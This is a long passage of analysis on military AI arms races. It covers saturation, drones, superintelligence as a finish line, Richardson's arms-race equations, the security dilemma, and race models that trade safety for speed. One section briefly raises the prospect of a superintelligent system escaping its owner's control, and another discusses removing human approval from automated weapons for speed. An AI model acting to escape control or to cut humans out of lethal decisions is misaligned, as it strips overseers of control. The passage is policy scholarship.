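Sixteen years after the essay, Jennings (1974), an army colonel at the National War College in Washington, tested the thesis on the superpowers in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*. He called a race quantitative if one side's arms grew by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years and the rival responded with a similar increase. He called it qualitative if new kinds of weapon replaced the old ones about every five years.

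By these rules there was a quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and possibly another from 1961 to 1968. After 1968 the race was largely one-sided, because the Soviet Union kept adding launchers and the United States did not. Strategic weapons went through six revolutionary changes in 28 years, from atomic bombers to missiles with several separately aimed warheads. That averages one change every 4.7 years, just inside his limit. But he seems to have counted the first atomic bombers as one of the six changes. Without them the average is 5.6 years, which is too slow to meet his test for a race.

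American fear of war declined as the arms race shifted toward weapon quality. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. Jennings concluded that the record gave qualified support to Huntington, because the two sides had reached rough parity and a more stable relationship without going to war.

That qualification matters because, during the same years, each country became able to destroy the other and the Soviet Union began to worry about its border with China. Either change could have made Moscow more careful, whatever kind of race it was in. The French thinker Raymond Aron, whom Jennings cites, took the opposite view, that the race in quality was the main threat to coexistence. One pair of nuclear-armed rivals is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

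The study is also evidence that an arms race can reach saturation in one measure and continue in another. The United States began cutting its bomber force in 1963 and stopped adding missiles in 1967, as one would expect of a country that had enough. But the number of warheads it could deliver kept rising, because engineers found ways to put more of them on each missile.

### Could military AI reach saturation?

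Saturation would be a welcome ending for military AI, since the rivals could stop without trusting or defeating each other. Nothing like it has happened with drones. A small nuclear force can be enough because a city cannot move or reliably defend itself, but a drone has to get past jammers, guns and other drones, all of which the enemy keeps improving. The Lupynis drone, for example, has a guidance module because Russian jamming cut the pilot's video feed.

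Ferguson, who invests in AI companies, reports that Ukrainian firms in direct contact with front-line units now measure their product cycles in weeks. He expects that only AI-enabled defences could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones. If he is right, the drones and defences an army needs depend on those of its enemy. A drone stockpile that was adequate in spring could be inadequate by autumn if the enemy updated its software, even without either side building more drones. Huntington expected a race to keep restarting under these conditions, when innovations arrive much faster than either side can outbuild the other.

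An arms race could partly stop if defence became much easier than attack. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit. The war in Ukraine gives his guess some support. Ferguson describes how the front line there has become a 20-mile-wide zone where soldiers often survive for only minutes. A state that wanted only to hold its border might then need less military power than one that wanted to cross it. But it would still have to keep its drones up to date, and the attacker would have a strong incentive to look for a way to break the stalemate.

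Decision support is more likely to have a ceiling, because some things cannot be predicted with any amount of computing power. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. An enemy's AI cannot know the result until the order goes out. Whether a war will break out in a given year, or turn nuclear, depends on too many small events for any program to forecast reliably. Past a certain point, then, better software should add little to a commander's foresight.

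A commander might not recognise that point when they reached it. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so there are few real outcomes to check forecasts against. Fearon warns that it will be very hard to tell whether AI predictions have improved or are badly misleading. A government that cannot tell will probably keep buying. Its rival can also make the battlefield harder to interpret by adding decoys, and a system that worked on last year's battlefield would then need replacing. A race for speed would also be hard to end. Maven helped American forces strike about 340 targets a day, and at some rate the supply of missiles or real targets must become the limit. But a rival who decides faster may still have an advantage, so neither side would want to stop first.

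Missile defence is the most worrying case because it could undo the existing saturation. If a country could shoot down every incoming warhead, its rivals would lose their ability to retaliate. Fearon doubts that AI can make this possible. An attacker could use hypersonic missiles that change course at random, or add cheap decoys until the defender's computers could not keep up. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the country instead of using missiles, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

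Attempts to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons could still cause a great deal of arming. American missile defences, and the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them, appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a warhead across an ocean. Fearon accepts that AI may lead to more racing of this kind. He argues that nuclear states will find a way to keep their retaliation secure. That is somewhat reassuring, but they will have to keep finding new ways as the threat changes. Nuclear saturation therefore seems unlikely to provide a clear endpoint, since states must keep spending to maintain it.

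### Superintelligence as a finish line

Some people believe the race has an endpoint in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A less advanced kind of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), would do most mental tasks at least as well as the best people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote this along with a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". In the same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first.

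The case for a decisive advantage depends on AI that does AI research. If each generation of programs helps build the next, progress could speed up sharply, and a small lead might grow into an enormous one before a rival could respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review what the leader might do with such a lead. It might leave a rival unable to retaliate by finding and destroying the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building a missile defence without gaps.

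Katzke and Futerman work out what it would take for superintelligence to put one state's rivals at its mercy, though they do not argue that this will happen. The gain in military power would have to be sudden, because other states could see a gradual one coming and build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities isn't at that rival's mercy.

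Fearon thinks the second requirement is very unlikely to be met. To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of machines would have to work perfectly in an operation that nobody could test at full scale. The defender also has cheap countermeasures. If the oceans became transparent, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal. Even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, supply chains and training before an army can use it, and intelligence alone does not remove these steps.

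Fearon admits one exception. He does not know what anyone could do if an AI could take control of the minds of an enemy's generals or leaders. Rendall and colleagues focus on this weakness. They object to his doubt that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, because a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They mention a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it does not show that a first strike would work. Someone who expects a decisive advantage should be able to say how superintelligence would get round at least some of the particular obstacles Fearon has identified.

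### How long a lead might last

Even a real breakthrough would not end the race if rivals soon caught up. The nuclear record suggests they would, since the Soviet Union soon matched both the American atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb. Espionage could shorten a lead in AI too. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and they warn that rivals might steal an American project's trained models. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the results of the training without paying for it.

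Some developers publish their models' weights, so people can get them without stealing them. Ferguson notes that the website Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models and datasets from many countries. He thinks governments will never fully control the ingredients of AI weapons, which also include ordinary chips and drone designs. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

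None of this shows how many months the best open models, or the best Chinese ones, are behind the leader. Ferguson gives no figure to support his view that China is near parity. Comparing public models would only partly answer the question, because a company can use its strongest model internally before releasing it. Those unreleased models would matter most if AI research speeds itself up.

Whether a lead is decisive also depends on how long it takes to use. Huntington thought followers were safe because weapons took years to produce. That delay offers less protection against software, which an army can install on thousands of existing drones overnight. It still offers strong protection against anything an army must build, such as a missile shield or a fleet of submarine hunters. A six-month lead could therefore win a battle between drone forces without coming close to disarming a nuclear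 power. It would be decisive against China or the United States only if AI sped up production as well as invention.

### Why winning might be self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the premises of the argument for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a race under these conditions would be extremely dangerous even for the likely winner.

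The immediate danger is war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before that happened, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but rivals would probably notice the electricity use, the construction and the movement of researchers. Rivals might also hold back because they thought they could still win, but then the race would be very close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

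A state that got through this period could still lose control of the system it had built. That risk would be greater if the system gave it a decisive advantage, because a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies could also defeat its owner. Gaining such an advantage would also require very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive such a concentration of power.

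Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should address the problem of control by building a comfortable lead and then using part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not start a war to stop the project and that Washington would choose to slow down once it was ahead. They see little sign that the present American administration would slow down.

They are less sure that a rival would attack. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to picture either country going to war with a nuclear power over a computing project that seems harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival could see that an AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

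Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should both prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. In one of their examples, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if America does not. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. The argument shows that racing is a poor choice for states that trust each other to hold back, but accepting the argument would not make them trust each other.

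It also applies only to people who believe the race has a finish line. Someone who thinks AI will bring a long series of smaller advantages has no reason to expect a preventive war over any one of them, or to expect the race to end with superintelligence.

### When rivals disagree about the endpoint

The United States and China may not have the same goal. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is in such a race. American policy is also inconsistent. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his government has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

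Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for war and peace than what it can do. He suggests that China might be content to let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and try to put them to better use. A Chinese government with this plan would want to spy on American laboratories and would have no reason to bomb them.

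This disagreement could keep the peace for some time, since a state that doesn't think the race has an endpoint will not panic when its rival nears a supposed one. It also makes each side easy to misread. An American official who believes in a decisive advantage may mistake ordinary Chinese progress or spying for a rush to build superintelligence, and speed up in response. China could then decide that it has to race after all, which Rendall and colleagues fear may happen if the American view takes hold.

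The sceptical state could also change its mind late. Huntington thought war was most likely when a state ignores its rival's build-up for years and then tries frantically to catch up, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. They could at least count German aircraft and divisions. A government that came to believe in superintelligence only after its rival's AI had begun to improve itself might have a few months to respond and would have no reliable way of knowing how far behind it was.

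## How arming provokes arming: Richardson's model and the security dilemma

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out when an arms race would settle down by itself and when it would keep growing. He was a Quaker who began to describe the causes of war in equations during the First World War, when he served in an ambulance unit. His equations became widely known through *Arms and Insecurity*, published in 1960, seven years after his death. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the model's two central equations to supply and demand curves, which economists use to organise their thinking without expecting them to hold exactly.

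### Richardson's equations

Let x be the arms of one country and y the arms of its rival. Richardson assumed that they change over time, t, as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms. The more the rival has, the faster the country builds. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows this growth because existing arms take money and effort to maintain. The last term, g, is grievance, which does not depend on either country's arms. It is positive if the country is dissatisfied and negative if it is content. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with its own numbers l, b and h. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, left out the names of the nations because he took the motives to be common to mankind,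 though he allowed that the numbers might differ between nations.

Arms stop growing when both rates are zero, so that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. The second of these gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting that into the first and multiplying by b gives abx = klx + kh + bg, and the steady level of the first country's arms is therefore

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

The two countries will move towards this level only if ab > kl. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, proves this formally, but a single purchase also shows why. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The rival eventually responds with l/b units, and the first country responds to those with k/a times as many, or kl/ab units. If kl/ab is less than one, each round is smaller than the last and the responses die out. If it is more than one, each round is larger and the race never settles.

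An example with invented numbers shows how much the strength of the reaction matters. If two identical countries start with no arms, and a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, the formula reduces to 10/(1 − k).

| Reaction (k = l) | Arms after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Steady level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 63 | 86 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 22 | 172 | 639 | None |

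At 1.1 the formula gives −100, an impossible stock of weapons, and both countries arm without limit. The table also shows that such a race would be hard to recognise early. After two years, each country has 18 units in the race that will stop and 22 in the race that will not, so even someone with a perfect count of the weapons could hardly tell the two races apart.

A third state can remove the endpoint. Smith points out that three countries together may be unstable even if each pair is stable. If three identical countries each react to each rival with a strength of 0.9, each country's total reaction is 1.8, which exceeds its fatigue of 1, so their arms grow forever. Any two of them would have stopped at 100. The United States arms with both China and Russia in mind, so a calculation that includes only one rival could understate the risk of an endless race.

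Spending would continue even at a steady level. Smith notes that x can stand for a stock of weapons or for annual military expenditure. If it is expenditure, a steady level means spending the same amount every year. If it is a stock, the weapons must be replaced as they become obsolete. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a country has settled at 100 units, each costing 1. If the weapons become obsolete in ten years, it must spend 10 a year to maintain that level. If they become obsolete in one year, it must spend 100. This expense would presumably increase the country's fatigue and lead it to hold fewer weapons. If fatigue doubled to 2 on both sides, with k still at 0.9, the steady level would fall to about 9 units. But replacing all 9 every year would cost almost as much per year as maintaining 100 units that lasted a decade.

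The equations also allow an arms race between two countries that are both content. If g and h are −10 and the reaction coefficient is 1.1, both countries will disarm if each has 80 units, but both will keep building if each has 120, only because each worries about the other's weapons. According to the lecture notes, Richardson thought that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent was defensiveness of this kind.

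### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the same problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with a householder putting bars on the windows, which alarms only burglars. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany aimed its fleet at Britain, but thinks Grey overlooked what the Germans knew well, that their trade and colonies were vulnerable to Britain in any quarrel.

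A British army memorandum of 1903 used this reasoning to recommend building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. According to the memorandum, if only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. The memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, and Jervis says this omission strongly biased the analysis.

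Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated or attacked by surprise can wait to see what its rival does instead of responding to the first ambiguous sign of danger. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about whether the United States was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought that coming second would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

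In a note to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser points out a gap in Jervis's argument. Jervis explained why a state that arms is less safe once its rival responds than it was just after its own build-up, but not why it would be less safe than before it started. It may be just as safe as before, only with less money. To show that arming has backfired, one has to find some further loss, such as wasted money, a more hostile rival, or new weapons that make attacking easier for both sides. Poison gas is a fairly clear case. Scharre writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that German interest in gas before its use in the First World War came partly from fear of French work on it, and that gas increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

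Arming can also be the right choice. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Glaser argues that if a state's situation requires a build-up, arming is its best policy, even if it results in war. A race makes war unnecessarily likely when a state arms more than its situation requires, or in the wrong way. Much therefore depends on what the rival wants. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser distinguishes a greedy state, which others should deter, from an insecure one, which more arms may only frighten. He also objects to assuming the worst when a rival's motives are uncertain, because this leads to policies that are too provocative.

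This correction rules out arguing from the race alone, either that the United States must build because China is building or that it must not build because China will respond. It doesn't establish which kind of rival a government faces. Two American officials could accept everything Glaser says and still disagree about the drone budget if one believes China wants only to be secure and the other believes it wants to dominate Asia.

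### Competition in speed of combat

The security dilemma may be worst where armed forces compete to act faster. As US deputy secretary of defence, Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" while its own machines still only helped people decide. The Terminators might decide faster, he said, "even if they're bad". Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma. He thinks people and machines together usually make the best decisions, so a state that automated everything might be accepting worse decisions to avoid being slower.

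Speed also removes the protection that Jervis thought could calm the security dilemma. A state with enough time can let an ambiguous warning pass. If a rival's drones could destroy the state's air defences within minutes of such a warning, waiting would be much more dangerous, and its commanders would have good reason to let software respond at once. The rival would then have less time to respond as well.

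One of Richardson's less successful equations describes this competition rather well. In it, each country reacts to the gap between the other's arms and its own, instead of to the other's total. Richardson thought it was an inadequate account of arms races because it leads to a steady level, and real races do occur. But in combat each side needs to be faster than the enemy, so it watches the gap. For two identical countries the gap is zero, and the steady level is grievance divided by fatigue (g/a). If grievance is 10, the steady level is 10 when fatigue is 1 and 100 when fatigue is 0.1. With no fatigue there is no steady level, and both sides keep getting faster although neither gets ahead.

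The endpoint then depends on what restrains each side regardless of what its rival does. Money may do little, since an army can copy software cheaply once someone has written it. Commanders' reluctance to lose control and the institutional preference for reliable equipment that Scharre describes are probably stronger restraints, but neither sets an obvious stopping point. As an army automates its sensors, communications and weapons, the person who approves the attack becomes the slowest part of the process, and removing that person becomes the largest remaining gain in speed. Physical limits, such as how fast a missile flies, would stop the competition only after that.

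Something similar has already happened in financial markets, where programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices move suddenly and sharply. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading for a fixed time when a price moves too quickly. Scharre worries that armed forces have no regulator who could impose such a pause on both sides. Forces could end up fighting faster than their political leaders could give orders, which would make a war harder to limit or end. Flash crashes show that fast programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but we can't infer from them how often this would happen in war, where the programs would have different tasks and much less data about their opponents.

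As of 2026, armies had only partly handed control of the fighting to machines. In 2021, machines already controlled it in some narrow tasks, such as defending a ship or a base against incoming missiles (Scharre, 2021). *Ukraine's Drone War* (Kasapoğlu, 2026) describes a Russian strike drone, the V2U, that appears to pick its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence published the drone's technical details in 2025. The V2U reportedly carries a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia module, enough to recognise targets and navigate without a pilot. Kasapoğlu treats it as an exception, since a person still flies or supervises most drones.

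Work's report has "machine-speed" in its title, but much of its evidence is about people who get information quickly. In Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainians using their Delta system notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. The NATO troops moved as though nobody could see them. This is good evidence that a slower army suffers badly, so Work's question is serious, but it doesn't show that the winner must remove its people, since the Ukrainians kept theirs. Ukraine also chose to steer its sea drones by satellite link instead of waiting for full autonomy, partly because human operators could adapt to changing conditions.

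Besides speed, the need to get drones past jamming pushes militaries towards autonomy. An agreement to slow down decisions would not remove that need, even if both sides complied.

### Evidence for and against action and reaction

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. He compared the military spending of France and Russia with that of Germany and Austria-Hungary, and assumed for simplicity that the two alliances reacted equally strongly and tired equally fast. The four countries together spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. For each extra £1 million they spent, their spending grew about £0.73 million a year faster. Richardson called the fit to a straight line marvellously good. In his model, this slope means that reaction was well above fatigue, so spending had no level at which it would settle.

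The line has only four points, however, and Germany alone accounts for more than half of the jump in the last year. More generally, Smith points out that very different causes can produce the same curve. Spending would also grow exponentially if each country had an arms industry that kept asking for more, or if both alliances were responding to somebody else. Later researchers therefore looked for direct signs that one country's spending followed another's. Smith concludes that they found only limited evidence of a stable relationship. The best case was India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, but that pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

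The Cold War is the main case against the theory. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the 1960s, believed that an "action-reaction phenomenon" drove the two superpowers and that Moscow would counter any American attempt to get ahead. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) criticises him for assuming that neither its economy nor the years needed to build weapons would slow the Soviet Union down.

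Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested one popular version of the idea, that American officials always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built too much in response. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given to Congress. The Soviet Union ended up with more than the midpoint of the forecast range in 49 cases and more than the highest figure in 42. The "missile gap" of about 1960 was an overestimate, but only of intercontinental missiles. Over the same period, American officials greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles the Soviet Union was building for use against Europe.

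Wohlstetter also denied that a large threat must produce a large response. In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), he notes that McNamara gave the growth of Soviet missile forces as his reason for not building a thick missile defence around American cities, which would have cost too much for what it could do. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because its experts had underestimated future Soviet rockets. American spending on strategic forces had also been falling since the plateau of 1956–61, although one would expect it to rise in a spiral.

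Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The forecasts refute the claim that American exaggeration drove the race, but they do not explain why the Soviet Union built so much. Richardson's model is also consistent with one side's forces shrinking while the other's grew. In the model, a country reacts to how many weapons its rival has, not to how many the rival is adding, so a country that started above its steady level would cut its forces while a rival that started below its own would build. And the number of warheads that American missiles could deliver was rising even as American budgets fell.

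Studies of how the two governments chose their weapons are harder to reconcile with the model. In one of the secret studies that Costlow and colleagues review, Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe of the research organisation RAND found that responses varied too much for any general theory to cover. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), James Schlesinger, later a defence secretary, and his RAND colleagues explained the Soviet preference for shorter-range missiles by the fact that Soviet planners remembered the German invasion of 1941 and expected the next attack to come from Western Europe too. American analysts had trouble understanding this preference because they were looking for a response to American forces.

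In Payne (2021), *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, speakers from the same institute go further, saying that American programmes were never the main cause of a nuclear arms race. They point out that Soviet offensive forces grew most after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, although the treaty's supporters had expected it to remove the need to race. The speakers were defending American nuclear modernisation, and they chose cases in which critics of American weapons had made predictions. But a Soviet general, Nikolai Detinov, did say that the treaty freed resources for new missiles. In that case, American restraint affected what the Soviet Union built but did not make it build less.

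Domestic causes do not necessarily push spending up. Les Aspin, a member of Congress, said in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was between the army and the navy, never with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter replied that bureaucracies also employ people to cut budgets, and that they are better known for sluggishness than for spending freely.

The war in Ukraine has produced a much tighter pattern of action and reaction than the nuclear competition did. Kasapoğlu describes how Russian troops put cages, improvised armour and camouflage on their vehicles, which makes Ukrainian recognition software trained on older pictures less reliable. Ukraine then updates the software with new pictures. The two sides use drones and jammers against each other every day, so engineers quickly learn what has stopped working. Nuclear missiles sat in their silos for decades, and neither side found out how they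 would perform. The United States and China are in a similar position with their military software. Their armies have not fought each other with it, so each would have to guess what it was responding to.

Richardson's model is still useful for asking how much of a build-up is a reaction to a rival, which affects how much restraint can achieve. Suppose one of the two identical countries in the earlier example, each with a grievance of 10 and a fatigue of 1, gives up all its arms. The other still keeps 10 units for reasons of its own. That is a cut from 100 units if the reaction is 0.9, but from only 11 if it is 0.1, so in the second case the first country's disarmament has achieved almost nothing. Harold Brown's remark that the Soviet Union built whether or not the United States did describes a rival with a weak reaction. But such a rival should also react little to increases, which weakens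 the fear of an endless spiral. For military AI, nobody can yet estimate the reaction on either side, because the spending figures are too poor.

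## Innovation races with and without an endpoint

Richardson's equations describe the number of weapons each side has, so they are of little use for studying a contest to invent better ones. Economists have modelled such contests since about 1980, mainly to explain how much companies spend on research. In some models, the first player to reach a set goal wins a prize and the race ends, as when a company wins a patent. In others, the players go on innovating indefinitely, and whichever is ahead earns more until it loses the lead.

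A military AI race to superintelligence would have an endpoint, while a race to build successively better drones and targeting programs would not. This difference affects which side should try hardest and how much safety that side will give up to go faster.

### Races with a finish

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyses two players competing for a prize they cannot share. The paper shows that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. Competition affects the winner's behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage of the race.

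An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 10, each step towards it costs 3, and players take one step at a time. The leader is two steps from the prize and its rival is three. The rival would pursue it if it were alone, since it would spend 9 to gain 10. But the leader needs to spend only 6, so it has good reason to keep going, and it will arrive first if it does. The rival drops out because it would spend money and win nothing, and the leader can then finish at the pace it would have chosen without a rival.

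In the model, the winner depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how far from the finish line it starts. A state could therefore beat a more efficient competitor by valuing the prize more.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* sets out the conditions under which even a tiny head start makes rivals give up. A follower gives up only if it has no hope of overtaking the leader, and it competes vigorously if it can "leapfrog" the leader by making a discovery that puts it in front. In military AI, a state can leapfrog by downloading published models, stealing secret ones or taking apart a captured drone. A small American or Chinese lead therefore gives little reason to expect the other country to drop out.

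### Trading safety for speed

In the patent models, the only danger is losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the risk that the winner's invention causes a disaster. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

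A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, teams tend to differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster,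 which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones, with s = c/(en − e + 1) up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the best team wins and its safety is Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. At that level the second team would not gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

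| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and his co-authors found this surprising and called it an information hazard, meaning the teams would be better off not knowing. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, as in the last row.

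More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take big risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. In support of the general pattern, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

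The result about information has held up less well. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states building a dangerous military technology. They objected to the assumption that the best performer always wins, since research depends partly on luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, k, and on how decisive the race is, m:

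chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and no longer means enmity. If state 1 leads by 0.5, it wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when m is 10.

States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, the calming effect is stronger. Their example of this effect is Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. They expect races to be highly decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, as much military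 software is. But a slightly better drone program may not be a large enough prize for anyone to abandon safety.

The formula for public information also implies that a comfortable lead makes the leader careful, as Aschenbrenner hoped an American lead would. But the laggard can also cause an accident. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy a technology before learning to reduce its risks, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival holds back from deploying early unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a model by Stafford and co-authors finds that between bitter enemies the risk grows as the gap widens. A larger American lead could therefore make American engineers more careful and Chinese engineers less careful, or the reverse if China were ahead.

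### Races without a finish

In all these models the race ends when somebody wins. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, instead studied two firms that innovate repeatedly. The state of the competition is the gap between them, the number of innovations one has introduced minus the number the other has. More effort makes a firm more likely to improve its position. Hörner looked for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's effort depends only on the current gap and neither firm could do better by changing its plan, whatever the gap.

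Hörner found that a firm invests when it is sufficiently far ahead, to outstrip its rival and make its lead last. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to keep its rival from getting too far ahead to catch. The firms generally don't try hardest when they are level, although that might seem natural.

A country that is already ahead might therefore spend heavily on its military to discourage its rival for good, after which it could spend less. From outside, this would look much like a country that did not know when to stop.

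Rasmusen came to a different answer in *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989), a draft he later abandoned because too many similar papers were appearing. In his model a player can only be ahead, level or behind. Both players try hardest when they are level, because effort may then both win the lead and prevent the rival from winning it. When one player is ahead, it tries harder than the follower in every period except the last. A follower who catches up gets a better position but then has to put in the high effort of a level contest. A leader who stays in front avoids that extra effort, so it has more to gain from trying hard.

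Much of the disagreement probably comes from the models' different rules. Rasmusen's leader can never be more than one step ahead, so it cannot invest to get out of its rival's reach, which is one of the two reasons Hörner gives for investing. Rasmusen himself thought it useless merely to work out who tries harder in one particular model. For military AI, it is more useful to ask whether a leader could get out of reach. That seems unlikely for drone guidance software, which a rival can capture and study, but more plausible for computing power, because new chip factories and data centres take a long time to build.

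### Perpetual races in the laboratory

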